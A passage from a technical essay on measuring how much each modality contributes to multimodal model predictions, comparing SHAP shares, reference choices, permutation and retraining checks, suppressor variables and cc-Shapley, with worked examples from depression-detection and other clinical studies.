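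For a woman with a pitch of 210 Hz, the output is 0.30 when both inputs are absent, because the method copies pitch and sex together from real people. When only her sex is present, half the copied voices are men's, and the average output is 0.40. When her pitch is present, the output is 0.30 whether or not her sex is also present. The Shapley values are therefore −0.05 for audio and +0.05 for sex. By absolute size, each modality gets 50% of the credit in a model that gives every real person the same prediction. The conditional version would copy only women's voices when her sex is present, so both modalities would get zero.

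If each column is a player, SHAP can combine parts of two people's sentence embeddings into one that may not correspond to anything a person could say. Treating each whole modality as a player avoids this, because every transcript embedding then comes from a real interview and only its pairing with the other modalities is artificial.

The conditional version avoids unrealistic pairs in principle, but it requires estimating the distribution of speech given a transcript. Three modalities need only six such distributions, one for each way of keeping some modalities and removing the others, but each covers hundreds of columns. Chen and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that all inputs are jointly normal. For the 680 columns in Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's design, this still requires estimating 231,540 variances and covariances, but the standard DAIC-WOZ training set has only 107 interviews.

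More flexible methods train a second model. Frye and colleagues train either a generative model that fills in the absent inputs or a network that estimates $v(S)$ directly. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also estimates $v(S)$ directly, by training a substitute model to match the original model's predictions when some inputs are hidden. Errors in the second model become errors in the shares, and their direction is hard to predict. If the second model misses the link between voice and transcript, the result is close to the marginal one. If it overfits and treats each transcript as if it identified the speaker's exact voice, the transcript is credited with information that the original model took from the voice. In the two-score example, these errors could put the ignored voice's share anywhere between 0% and 50%.

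### References in published clinical models

Published clinical models use different references, sometimes within the same model. *Explainable text-tabular models for predicting mortality risk in companion animals* (Burton, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) used a vet's notes and a table of facts such as age and breed to predict whether a pet would die within 28 days. It replaced removed words with mask tokens and removed table values with values from other animals. Each method is usual for its type of data, but the table's credit is measured relative to other animals and the text's credit relative to a hidden note.

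A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the final prediction is the plain average of a text model and a table model, and both give one animal a 0.70 probability of death. The table model's average for other animals is 0.50, so the table gets half of 0.20, or 0.10. The share for text depends on its reference:

| Reference for the text | Text model's output | Credit for text | Text share |
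|---|---|---|---|
| Every word masked | 0.30 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Other animals' notes | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50% |

A fully masked note won't necessarily give 0.30. BERT, one of the two language models that Burton and colleagues used, was trained on text with about 15% of the words masked, so a note with every word masked is very unlike its training data.

This affects some of the paper's findings more than others. Giving the text model more weight in the average made text features more important. That would happen with any fixed reference, because the weight multiplies the text model's whole contribution. The paper also reports that PetBERT, a version of BERT further trained on veterinary records, relied more on the notes than BERT did. This finding is less certain, since the two models may respond differently to masked text.

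Using the same reference for every modality doesn't solve the problem. *APOEFormer* (Nguyen, Woods and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether people carry APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, from blood tests, brain scans, gut bacteria and other data. It uses an embedding of all zeros as the reference for every modality. But its encoders scale every embedding to length 1, so they can never produce all zeros, and none of the 23 participants had a modality missing.

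With zeros as the reference, a modality can get credit just for being present. If a modality's embeddings were almost identical for everyone, replacing them with their average would change the output very little, and the modality would get almost no credit. Replacing them with zeros could change the output a lot, even though the embeddings would barely help identify who carries the gene. Blood metabolites had the highest score (0.449), followed by blood counts (0.357), gut bacteria (0.346) and inflammatory markers (0.339). Metabolites were also the most accurate modality when used alone, which gives some independent support for ranking them first. The other three scores are so close that a different reference might well change their order.

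*Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* takes a third approach, replacing removed inputs with averages of clusters of similar training cases. These averages are closer to real data than zeros are, but the model's inputs include both each modality's features and a prediction computed from those features. KernelSHAP can therefore keep a patient's speech features while replacing the prediction computed from them, creating a combination no patient could have.

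Keeping the reference fixed makes some comparisons safer. Cappellazzo and colleagues set absent audio and video features to zero and accept that this may not match averaging over real values. They argue that differences between models and conditions are still meaningful because the masking is always the same. This argument is convincing when comparing one model at different noise levels, but less so when comparing different models, which may respond to zeros differently.

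The most direct check is to repeat the analysis with a second reference. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) did this for a model that predicts brain activity from several modalities, replacing a modality first with its average embedding and then with data from another time window. The two attribution maps had a correlation of 0.994, so the choice hardly affected the pattern across the brain. But a correlation can miss a shift that affects every region equally, so it helps to compare the percentages too. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, by contrast, the reference affected how much credit went to tests that a patient had never had.

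## Using an input versus predicting better because of it

A model can use an input heavily without predicting any better because of it. Even if the analyst has picked a sensible rule and reference, and the share does measure reliance, separate evidence is needed for the second premise, that having the modality makes the model more accurate on people outside its training data.

Suppose half the patients in a study are depressed, and a model starts every patient at a probability of 0.50. It adds 0.20 if the transcript suggests depression and subtracts 0.20 if it doesn't, and the transcript is right for 80% of patients in each group. The model also adds or subtracts 0.15 based on a feature of the voice that is unrelated to depression. Every patient then has an attribution of size 0.20 for text and 0.15 for audio, so audio accounts for 43% of the total attribution size. But the transcript alone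 determines whether the output is above or below 0.50, so accuracy is 80% with or without the voice feature. The AUC is also 0.80 either way.

If the voice moved the output by 0.25 instead, it would outweigh the transcript. Audio's share would rise to 56%, but accuracy would fall to 50% and the AUC to 0.65, and the model would do better without audio, its dominant input.

The SHAP values are correct in either case, because their calculation doesn't use the true label. Hasić and colleagues sort existing methods by whether they measure changes in a model's predictions, as SHAP does, or changes in its performance.

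### The case for leaving accuracy out

MM-SHAP ignores accuracy partly so that it works on wrong answers. The accuracy-based score that Parcalabescu and Frank criticise shows why this matters. For an image, it is

$$V = \text{Acc}(\text{image},\text{text}) - \text{Acc}(\varnothing,\text{text})$$

For a single case, each term is 1 or 0. If the model is wrong with the image and wrong without it, $V$ is zero, however far the image moved the output. A clinical model can do the same. Say the transcript alone gives a healthy patient a 0.55 probability of depression and the voice raises it to 0.80. The answer is wrong both times, so the voice scores zero despite adding 0.25. It would also score zero for a depressed patient with the same two outputs, since both are above the threshold. (AUC is more sensitive here, because it depends on how the model ranks patients and not on a threshold.)

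Accuracy-based scores also shrink as models get worse. A model that barely beats guessing has almost no accuracy to lose when you remove an input, even if it bases nearly all of its answers on that input. A developer trying to repair the model would want to know which input it relies on.

*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) adds that the dependence on accuracy has produced inconsistent findings. For example, studies disagree about whether image-and-text models rely more on the image or the text. But Parcalabescu and Frank note that the two studies on opposite sides had only one model in common, so some of the inconsistency may be a real difference between models.

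### The Perceptual Score

One of those two studies was by Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*. They took a trained model and shuffled one modality across the test cases, so that each question, for example, came with a picture belonging to some other question. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy:

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{Z}\bigl[\text{Acc}(\text{all modalities}) - \text{Acc}(m\ \text{shuffled})\bigr]$$

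They averaged over five shuffles per case. Dividing by $Z$ puts scores from different tasks or models on a common scale, and $Z$ can be either of two quantities. Dividing by 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer accounts for how much there was to gain on the task. Dividing by the model's own accuracy gives the fraction of that accuracy that depends on the modality. LXMERT answered 69.0% of questions about pictures correctly, but only 36.5% with the wrong pictures and 27.4% with the wrong questions. The unscaled scores are therefore 32.5 points for the image and 41.6 for the question. Always giving the most common answer would be right 31.4% of the time, so the image's score is 32.5/68.6, or 47%, of the possible gain.

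The choice of $Z$ matters for clinical data with groups of unequal size. If 69% of participants aren't depressed, always predicting "not depressed" is 69% accurate. A model can improve on that by at most 31 percentage points, so a loss of 3 points is about a tenth of the possible gain.

Gat and colleagues used the score to show that a more accurate model may get less of its accuracy from its inputs. On a version of the picture questions in which the common answers differ between training and test data, a method called CSS reached 57.9%, against 52.2% for an earlier method, LMH. For yes-or-no questions, though, CSS got 83.1% right with the correct pictures and 82.5% with the wrong ones. CSS creates extra training examples, which changed the proportions of "yes" and "no" answers and, for some kinds of question, brought them closer to those in the test data. When Gat and colleagues trained LMH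 on data with the new proportions, without changing the pictures or questions, it reached 57.5%, so nearly all of the improvement had come from the proportions.

Their SocialIQ example is closer to the clinical case. SocialIQ asks whether a statement about people in a video is true. The original model used the video, question and statement and got 64.8% right, while a model given only the statement got 68.7%. A standard sentiment tool with no training on the task got 66.7%, because true statements tended to be positive and false ones negative. Someone could have trained a three-modality model on this data, found that video had a respectable SHAP share, and concluded that the model uses faces to interpret social situations.

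### What shuffling and retraining miss

The Perceptual Score is a form of grouped permutation, which shuffles all features of a modality together across patients and can use any measure of performance. Its results describe the fitted model being tested. Because shuffling pairs inputs from different patients, it can create impossible combinations, as computing marginal SHAP values can.

Gat and colleagues point out that a low score can mean either that the model ignores the modality or that the modality contains too little information about the label. *SHAPE* (2022) notes that opposite effects can also cancel. Some patients receive a replacement from someone with the same label, and others from someone with a different label. If a depressed patient happens to sound cheerful, another depressed patient's voice may turn the model's wrong answer into a right one. For a more typical depressed patient,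 a healthy person's voice may turn a right answer into a wrong one. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when many predictions change.

Ablation by retraining removes the modality and fits a new model to the remaining inputs. It shows whether adding the modality to those inputs improves prediction. But the new model may get the same information from the remaining inputs, so a small drop in performance doesn't show that the original model ignored the modality. With a small dataset, two fits can also differ by chance.

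| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP share | How much the modality moves the fitted model's output | Whether the movement makes answers more accurate |
| Grouped permutation | How much performance the fitted model loses with other patients' data | Use that leaves performance unchanged |
| Retraining without the modality | How much performance improves when the modality is available | Use of information that other inputs can replace |
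| Training on the modality alone | How well the modality predicts by itself | What it adds alongside other inputs |

The word "reliance" can mean either using an input or predicting better because of it. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) uses "normalized reliance" for the fraction of accuracy a model loses when one modality is corrupted. Gat and colleagues likewise describe their score as the degree to which a model relies on a modality. Both scores measure predictive value in the sense used here.

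### Text, voice and face on DAIC-WOZ

Hamza-Cherif and Settouti applied several of these methods to the same interviews, which makes their study unusually useful for comparing them. After dropping sessions with missing or corrupted data, they had 180 DAIC-WOZ participants, of whom 56 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. They divided the participants into five groups and tested on each group in turn. They chose thresholds and stopping points on a separate part of the training data, so that no test label influenced the model. These are the average results for most of their models:

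| Inputs | Model | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Neural network | 0.519 | 0.567 |
| Audio | Neural network | 0.528 | 0.526 |
| Video | Neural network with attention | 0.522 | 0.568 |
| Text and video | XGBoost | 0.466 | 0.543 |
| Text and audio | XGBoost | 0.524 | 0.507 |
| All three | XGBoost | 0.471 | 0.528 |
| All three | LightGBM | 0.542 | 0.547 |
| Text and video | Late fusion | 0.446 | 0.552 |
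| All three | Late fusion | 0.532 | 0.558 |

All of these models perform close to chance. Tossing a coin for each participant would give an expected macro-F1 of about 0.48, slightly higher than the score of the XGBoost model with all three modalities.

That XGBoost design is the one whose SHAP shares put audio at 43.5%, close behind text by absolute sum and ahead of it by the mean per dimension. Yet adding audio to XGBoost's text and video left the macro-F1 almost unchanged (0.466 to 0.471) and lowered the AUC from 0.543 to 0.528. The AUCs varied between folds with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so this doesn't show that audio did harm. It does mean that there's no sign of a benefit from an input with more than two-fifths of the credit. (They ran SHAP on a single split with 36 test participants, so the explained model is a separate fit of the same design.)

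Overfitting could easily produce this pattern. In each round, the models were trained on 108 real participants, plus artificial mixtures of them. If the 148 audio columns were independent of one another and unrelated to depression, the strongest would still be expected to have a correlation of about 0.28 with the label among 108 people. A boosted tree model will split on such columns. Those splits also change the output for new participants, and TreeSHAP attributes the changes to audio even though they don't improve the predictions. The percentages add up to 100 whether the AUC is 0.95 or 0.50, so audio's share doesn't show whether audio makes the predictions more accurate.

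For grouped permutation, Hamza-Cherif and Settouti used their two strongest models with all three modalities, which didn't include XGBoost. They shuffled each modality 500 times among the test participants, with these average losses:

| Model | Modality shuffled | Loss of macro-F1 | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Text | 0.039 | 0.006 |
| LightGBM | Audio | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| LightGBM | Video | 0.035 | 0.057 |
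| Late fusion | Text | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Late fusion | Audio | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Late fusion | Video | 0.014 | 0.023 |

Audio's 43.5% SHAP share was computed for XGBoost and its AUC loss of 0.005 for LightGBM, so the two figures alone don't show that SHAP overstated audio's importance. Both models are collections of boosted trees, but they grow the trees differently and may have picked different columns. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti make this point and decline to reconcile the two rankings. They also found that the audio and video features are correlated, which complicates both methods. A direct comparison would need SHAP shares for LightGBM or permutation losses for XGBoost. The closest available comparison is between XGBoost's results with and without audio, which are consistent with the permutation losses.

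Even within LightGBM, the ranking of modalities depends on the measure, with text mattering most by macro-F1 and video by AUC. The model's AUC is only 0.047 above chance, so a loss of 0.057 from shuffling video would put it below chance. With a margin this small, I would not put much weight on the ranking.

### Did the voice help late fusion?

The best evidence for audio comes from late fusion. Adding audio to text and video raised the macro-F1 from 0.446 to 0.532. Of the 180 participants, 25 were classified correctly only with audio and 9 only without it, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.010). Hamza-Cherif and Settouti consider this consistent with audio making a useful contribution.

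The result looks weaker next to text alone. The text model classified 104 of the 180 participants correctly. Adding video lowered that to 90, and adding audio as well raised it to 106. The full model therefore classified two more participants correctly than text alone, but its AUC was slightly lower, at 0.558 rather than 0.567. Much of audio's apparent benefit may come from correcting whatever went wrong when video was added. The threshold is one possible cause of that problem, since adding audio to text and video raised the AUC, which needs no threshold, by only 0.006.

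Their test on E-DAIC used better models. They trained on 189 participants from the older sessions and tested on 86 from the new ones, using a different set of 46 acoustic and 49 facial measurements because the original features weren't available for the new sessions. On the new participants, text alone had an AUC of 0.710, audio 0.569 and video 0.515. Late fusion of all three got 0.676. To check whether the neural network caused the weak audio result, they also tried three simpler classifiers on the older participants' audio features, which had AUCs from 0.526 to 0.575.

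Equal-weight fusion makes this model rely on the voice, so any faithful measure of use will credit audio in proportion to how much the audio model's output varies. Yet the fused model ranked participants worse than the text model alone. When Hamza-Cherif and Settouti instead weighted each modality by how far its AUC exceeded 0.5, the fused AUC rose from 0.650 to 0.686 in an exploratory analysis of all 275 participants. Fusion found more of the depressed participants than text alone (72% against 59%) but also raised more false alarms, which some screening programmes might accept. Text alone classified 59 of the 86 participants correctly and fusion 54, a difference well within chance.

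### The leakage experiment

Checks based on accuracy are unreliable if the test is flawed. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti deliberately leaked information from the test participants to show how badly a test can go wrong.

They enlarged the training data with a version of MixUp, which blends the features of two participants into an artificial third:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2$$

One parent is depressed and the other isn't, and the artificial participant takes the label of whichever parent contributes more. Both parents come from the training data in the clean version, but in the leaky version only $x_1$ has to come from the training data, and $x_2$ can come from the test set.

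This slip matters because some artificial participants are probably near-copies of test participants, even though each is at least partly a training participant. The blending weight $\lambda$ comes from a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.35, which favours values near 0 and 1. About a quarter of the draws are below 0.1, which makes the blend at least 90% $x_2$. With 250 blends and a fifth of participants in the test set, we would expect about 40 blends in the training data to contain a test participant, and about 10 of these to be near-copies with the correct label.

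| Model | Clean macro-F1 | Leaky macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text and video, late fusion | 0.521 | 0.822 |
| Text and video, XGBoost | 0.500 | 0.795 |
| All three, late fusion | 0.514 | 0.785 |
| All three, XGBoost | 0.474 | 0.803 |

The leak added 27 to 33 percentage points, enough to make models that barely beat guessing look like a promising screening tool. The leaky version also had blends in the data used to choose thresholds, and it had a different number of blends, so the increase reflects the effect of the whole faulty procedure rather than of a single error.

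Leakage also changed the comparison between modalities. Adding audio to late fusion seemed to lower performance by nearly 4 points under leakage, but changed it by less than 1 point in the clean version. Grouped permutation would probably mislead under leakage too, because shuffling any modality would stop the model from recognising people it had effectively seen, making every modality look valuable.

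Hamza-Cherif and Settouti ran their explanation analyses on the clean fixed split, so the SHAP shares don't come from the leaky models, and leakage can't explain audio's 43.5%. But a reader couldn't tell this from the shares alone, because a table of percentages doesn't show whether a model's macro-F1 is 0.47 or 0.80.

### A useful input with a tiny share

The opposite mismatch appears in the study by Mu and colleagues of 39 people over 75, 17 with normal cognition and 22 with mild cognitive impairment. The researchers recorded video conversations and extracted features of the face, voice, language and heart rate (estimated from tiny changes in skin colour). One aim was to predict whether a person scored high or low on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short test of memory, attention and other abilities.

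Age, sex and years of education together predicted the MoCA best, with an AUC of 0.65. Acoustic features came next with 0.62, and no combination of modalities did clearly better than demographics alone. Age by itself had an AUC of only 0.53, perhaps because all the participants were old, so most of the information must have come from education and sex. Yet in the model with all inputs, demographics had the smallest share of the total SHAP attribution among 12 feature sets, at less than 2%. The largest shares went to summaries of how the voice and the sentiment of the words changed over time.

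The low share for demographics may partly reflect how Mu and colleagues calculated it. They used the mean per dimension and gave each distinct age its own column, along with separate columns for sex and education. Most of those columns contribute little for any one person, which lowers the average. The model may also have made little use of demographics once it had the other inputs. The published shares can't separate these two explanations.

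The AUCs are also uncertain. The reported margin of error of 0.01 comes from repeating the cross-validation 100 times on the same 39 people, so it reflects chance in how the data were split, not in who took part. With about 20 people in each group, the standard error from the choice of people is nearer 0.09. Demographics may therefore not predict better than speech, but the SHAP shares can't establish that speech is the better guide to MoCA scores when models using speech predicted no better than three demographic variables.

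The results for social isolation show more clearly a model relying on the wrong inputs. Transcript sentiment alone had an AUC of 0.74, while the best model with all inputs had 0.62. In that model, acoustic and heart-rate features had the largest SHAP shares, over 25% each. The extra inputs seem to have kept the model from using sentiment well. For the Clinical Dementia Rating, which measures how well people manage daily life, SHAP shares match predictive performance better. Acoustic features and sentiment had more than 25% each, audio alone reached an AUC of 0.75, and audio, language and demographics together reached 0.77.

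### Answering questions about music without listening

Share and accuracy also agree, at least for one model, in studies of language models that take audio as input. Morais and Fuentes tested two on MuChoMusic, a set of multiple-choice questions about recordings with four options each, so guessing gets 25%. They ran the test with and without a worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy, with example | Audio share, with example | Accuracy, without | Audio share, without |
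|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 44% | 23% | 47% | 21% |
| MU-LLaMA | 30% | 50% | 32% | 47% |

The more accurate model used the audio less. Within each model, the audio share was also about the same for right and wrong answers.

Qwen-Audio's low audio share makes sense given the results in *Are You Really Listening?* (Zang, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the same questions to 11 text-only language models and told them to guess. Eight scored over 50%, and the best got 56.4%, well above Qwen-Audio. When they replaced the recordings with random noise, models that take audio lost little accuracy, and one improved. So the music had a modest share and little predictive value on this test.

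Zang and colleagues say the questions are so easy to answer without the music because some wrong options are plainly irrelevant and general knowledge helps with the rest. When one text-only model was asked which instrument starts a piece, it ruled out "Rueful tune" because it isn't an instrument, then correctly chose acoustic guitar, reasoning that acoustic guitars often open songs. Zang and colleagues then wrote new wrong options and kept those that a text-only model was most likely to pick. On the revised questions, text-only models fell to about chance, and so did the audio models when given noise instead of music.

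The low share therefore reflects the questions as much as the model. When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe the recordings instead, its audio share rose to 0.73. Even on the multiple-choice questions, some positive attributions fell on the relevant part of the recording, such as the moment a bell rang when the question was about a bell.

By contrast, about half of MU-LLaMA's attribution went to the audio, yet the model scored only a little above chance. An analyst who took balanced shares as a sign of good multimodal reasoning would have preferred the worse model.

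### Why depression studies name different modalities

Studies of depression disagree about which modality matters most, partly because they measure different things.

*Harnessing multimodal approaches for depression detection using large language models*, by Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, compared models based on transcripts and facial data on E-DAIC, and text did best. *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders* (2025) removed modalities one at a time on data derived from DAIC and also found that text contributed most to predicting the severity of depression. Its combined model only matched the best single modality on accuracy, but fusion had other benefits, such as coping better with noisy or missing inputs.

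In *Multimodal Interpretable Depression Analysis using Visual Physiological Audio and Textual Data*, Kumar, Misra and colleagues (2025) report that video ranked first among four modalities, with 37.88% of the contribution. They evaluated the model on four datasets. Their measure is based on MultiViz, a toolkit for analysing multimodal models, and they describe it as each modality's contribution to performance. An equal split would be 25%, so video leads but does not dominate. Audio ranked first in the social media study by Hu and colleagues.

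| Study | Data | Measure | Leading modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamza-Cherif and Settouti | DAIC-WOZ | SHAP share, XGBoost | Text |
| Hamza-Cherif and Settouti | DAIC-WOZ | Loss of AUC after shuffling, LightGBM | Video |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | E-DAIC | Performance of separate models | Text |
| *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis* | Derived from DAIC | Removing modalities | Text |
| Kumar and colleagues (2025) | Four datasets | Contribution based on MultiViz | Video |
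| Hu and colleagues | Social media | Contribution analysis | Audio |

Text predicts best more often than any other input on the DAIC interviews, and the advantage of text alone on the 86 new E-DAIC participants fits that pattern. I think this is decent evidence that transcripts, in the form these studies use them, are the most useful input for predicting PHQ-8 scores on that family of recordings. It's much weaker evidence about voices and faces in general, because an embedding from a large language model draws on huge amounts of text, while the video features may be only the average positions of 68 points on a face. Better video features could change which input predicts best.

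An input's importance also depends on the outcome being predicted. In *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis*, text was the leading input for depression, but voice and face were critical for post-traumatic stress disorder.

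## Credit for inputs that say nothing about the outcome

An input can have a large share of the attribution, and even make a model more accurate, without being related to the illness. The third premise, that what the model uses is informative about the outcome, therefore needs its own evidence.

### A microphone that records only noise

Imagine that a clinic records each patient with two microphones. One picks up the patient's speech mixed with noise from the room, and the other picks up only the noise. Let $S$ be the severity of the illness, which the model has to predict and which the speech expresses perfectly, and let $N$ be the noise. The two are independent and standard normal. The channels are

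$$X_{\text{speech}} = S + N \qquad X_{\text{noise}} = N$$

The best model subtracts the noise channel from the speech channel, which leaves exactly $S$. The noise channel is called a suppressor because it is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model by cancelling noise in another input.

With the average patient as the reference, the marginal SHAP values are $S+N$ for the speech channel and $-N$ for the noise channel. A patient with $S=1$ and $N=2$ gets +3 for speech and −2 for noise, which add up to the correct answer of 1. Over many patients, the mean absolute value of each attribution is proportional to its standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{2}$ for speech and 1 for noise. The noise channel's share is therefore

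$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2}} \approx 41\%$$

The conditional version lowers the share to 31% but doesn't remove it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a similar problem with two classes and found that both versions credit the suppressor. They also found that permutation importance does. Most of the methods from the previous section have the same problem in the two-microphone example:

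| Measure | Speech channel | Noise channel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 59% | 41% |
| Share of mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 69% | 31% |
| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling | 4 | 2 |
| Rise in mean squared error after retraining without it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance in severity explained by the channel alone | 50% | 0% |

Only the last row shows that the noise channel is unrelated to severity.

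A suppressor can even dominate. If the noise came from four independent sources of equal strength, each with its own microphone, the noise modality would get 64% of the credit by absolute sum. Treating each modality as a single player would reduce this to 47%.

Suppressors in clinical data are less obvious than a spare microphone. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a sensor over an unaffected region to subtract noise. An explanation may then highlight both regions. Sex could play the same role in a depression model. Women's voices are higher on average than men's, so a model that uses unusually low pitch to detect depression needs the patient's sex to determine what is unusual. Sex can then get credit even if depression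 is equally common in the men and women sampled.

The problem isn't limited to models that subtract one input from another. Gjølbye and colleagues also built a case in which the label depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Noise contaminates the measurements of both signals, and a third input records the noise alone. KernelSHAP and two other common methods gave the third input substantial credit.

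The remedy, PatternLocal, extends an older idea of measuring how each input varies with the model's output instead of how much weight the model gives it. In the two-microphone example, the output is $S$. Its covariance is 1 with the speech channel and 0 with the noise channel, so the suppressor gets no credit. PatternLocal does this calculation on cases similar to the one being explained, and it gave the third input almost no credit.

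### The model does need the noise channel

Someone could defend the 41% by pointing out that, without the noise channel, the best available model explains only half of the variance in severity.

This reply is correct about the model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes unconditional association, where an input helps to predict the outcome on its own, from conditional association, where it helps once other inputs are known. The noise channel has only a conditional association with the outcome. A noise reading of 2 gives no information about a patient by itself, but combined with a speech reading of 3, it shows that the severity is 1.

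*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also distinguishes importance as influence on a model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the outcome. SHAP measures influence, so it can credit a suppressor without misdescribing the model. Removing the suppressor for being uninformative would lower the model's accuracy.

So the reply justifies keeping the second microphone, but not claiming that room noise is a sign of illness. Nobody would claim that about room noise, but the same mistake is easy to make about a modality that could plausibly reveal the illness. For example, the voice features in a depression model might mostly indicate a patient's age, which the model uses to interpret the transcript because older and younger people describe low mood differently. The voice features could then improve the predictions and get a large share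 of the attribution, and a reader would probably mistake this for evidence that depression can be heard in the voice.

### Colliders and cc-Shapley

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) trace the problem to the causes of the inputs. The speech channel in the example is a collider, a variable with two or more separate causes (here, severity and noise). Causes that are unrelated in general can become related among cases where the collider has the same value. For example, among patients whose speech channel reads 3, those with more noise must have less severe illness.

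Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. They model the patient's blood glucose as

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. In this model, 15% of patients have diabetes, and diabetes has no effect on breakfast.

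Suppose two patients both have a glucose reading of 140. The one who ate 50 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast has about a 99% probability of diabetes, while the one who ate 100 grams has about a 2% probability, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast negative credit, as if it protected against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's alternative, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, changes what it means for the other inputs to be known. To evaluate an input $X_j$ alongside a set of other inputs $K$, it calculates

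$$E[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(K)] - E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(K)]$$

and averages over the possible sets with the usual Shapley weights. The "do" means that we set the inputs in $K$ by intervention instead of observing them. If someone sets the glucose reading to 140 by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate then tells us nothing about diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. Glucose still gets credit for being more informative once we know about breakfast. Martin and Haufe prove that an input gets zero whenever the causal graph (a diagram of which variables cause which) implies that it is independent of the outcome.

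Colliders can also distort the credit for informative inputs. In another simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values were negative because it also raised two measures of blood sugar. Its cc-Shapley values were correctly positive.

With this method, the values no longer have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. In the two-microphone example, the patient with $S=1$ and $N=2$ gets 0 for noise and 1.25 for speech, although the prediction is only 1 above the baseline. A percentage of the total is therefore not a share of the prediction. The method describes how the inputs relate to the outcome, not how a particular fitted model uses them, so it can't replace SHAP as a measure of the model's reliance on them.

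The largest obstacle is that the researcher needs to know the causal graph. Each input also needs a fixed meaning, which rules out raw pixels, and it would be hard to draw a credible graph for the 384 numbers in a sentence embedding. A graph with one node for each modality is more realistic, but the method assumes that no hidden factor affects several of the variables, and a voice and a transcript from the same interview probably share many causes. Even so, a rough graph can help identify likely suppressors, such as an input that affects another input but has no plausible connection with the illness.

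Testing each input alone gives a suppressor zero credit, but Martin and Haufe object that this misses information that exists only in combinations of inputs. For example, if patients were depressed exactly when their tone of voice didn't match their words, neither might predict depression alone, but the two together would predict it perfectly.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Attribution can also follow how strongly an input stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by adding a translucent watermark to photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. They made three versions of the data:

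- **Class-linked:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to identify dogs.
- **Class-neutral:** half of each had it, so it revealed nothing about the animal.
- **Absent:** no picture had it.

They trained 25 image classifiers on each version, using five random splits of the data and five starting points for each split. They then tested every classifier on all three versions. These are the average AUCs with the watermark in a fixed position:

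| Training data | Tested on class-linked | Tested on class-neutral | Tested on absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Class-neutral | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

In the first row, the classifiers trained on class-linked data did much worse when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, which shows that they relied on it. The classifiers trained on class-neutral data did about equally well on all three versions.

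A useful explanation should therefore give the watermark much more credit in the first group of classifiers than in the second. To check, Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without. They divided the average absolute attribution per pixel in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture, so a score of 1 means that the area got no more credit than usual. For Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from the slope of a neural network's output between the reference and the input, the average scores for cats were:

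| Training data | Picture with watermark | Same picture without |
|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 1.87 | 1.10 |
| Class-neutral | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| Absent | 2.38 | 1.16 |

The watermark got almost as much credit when it was uninformative as when it was informative, and it got the most from classifiers trained without it. Across the five attribution methods, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in scores, while whether the training data was class-linked or class-neutral explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a classifier, produced similar scores.

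Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on properties of the picture and hardly at all on what the model learned. The first claim has better support than the second. A watermark that a classifier has never seen can still change its output, and the AUC of the classifiers trained without watermarks did fall when watermarks appeared, so some of the credit may reflect real effects on the output. But the results are strong evidence against inferring from an input's attribution that the input is informative, because the scores barely differed between classifiers for which it was known to be informative and classifiers for which it was not.

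A second experiment was closer to measuring a modality's share. Clark and colleagues divided each picture into hue, lightness and saturation and measured how much of the credit went to lightness. Every method except one gave lightness more credit in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not lightness had been linked to the class in training.

### Do the watermark results apply to other data?

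Besides Gradient SHAP, the study tested Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, all on one type of image network. It didn't test KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP, or use tabular, text or audio data.

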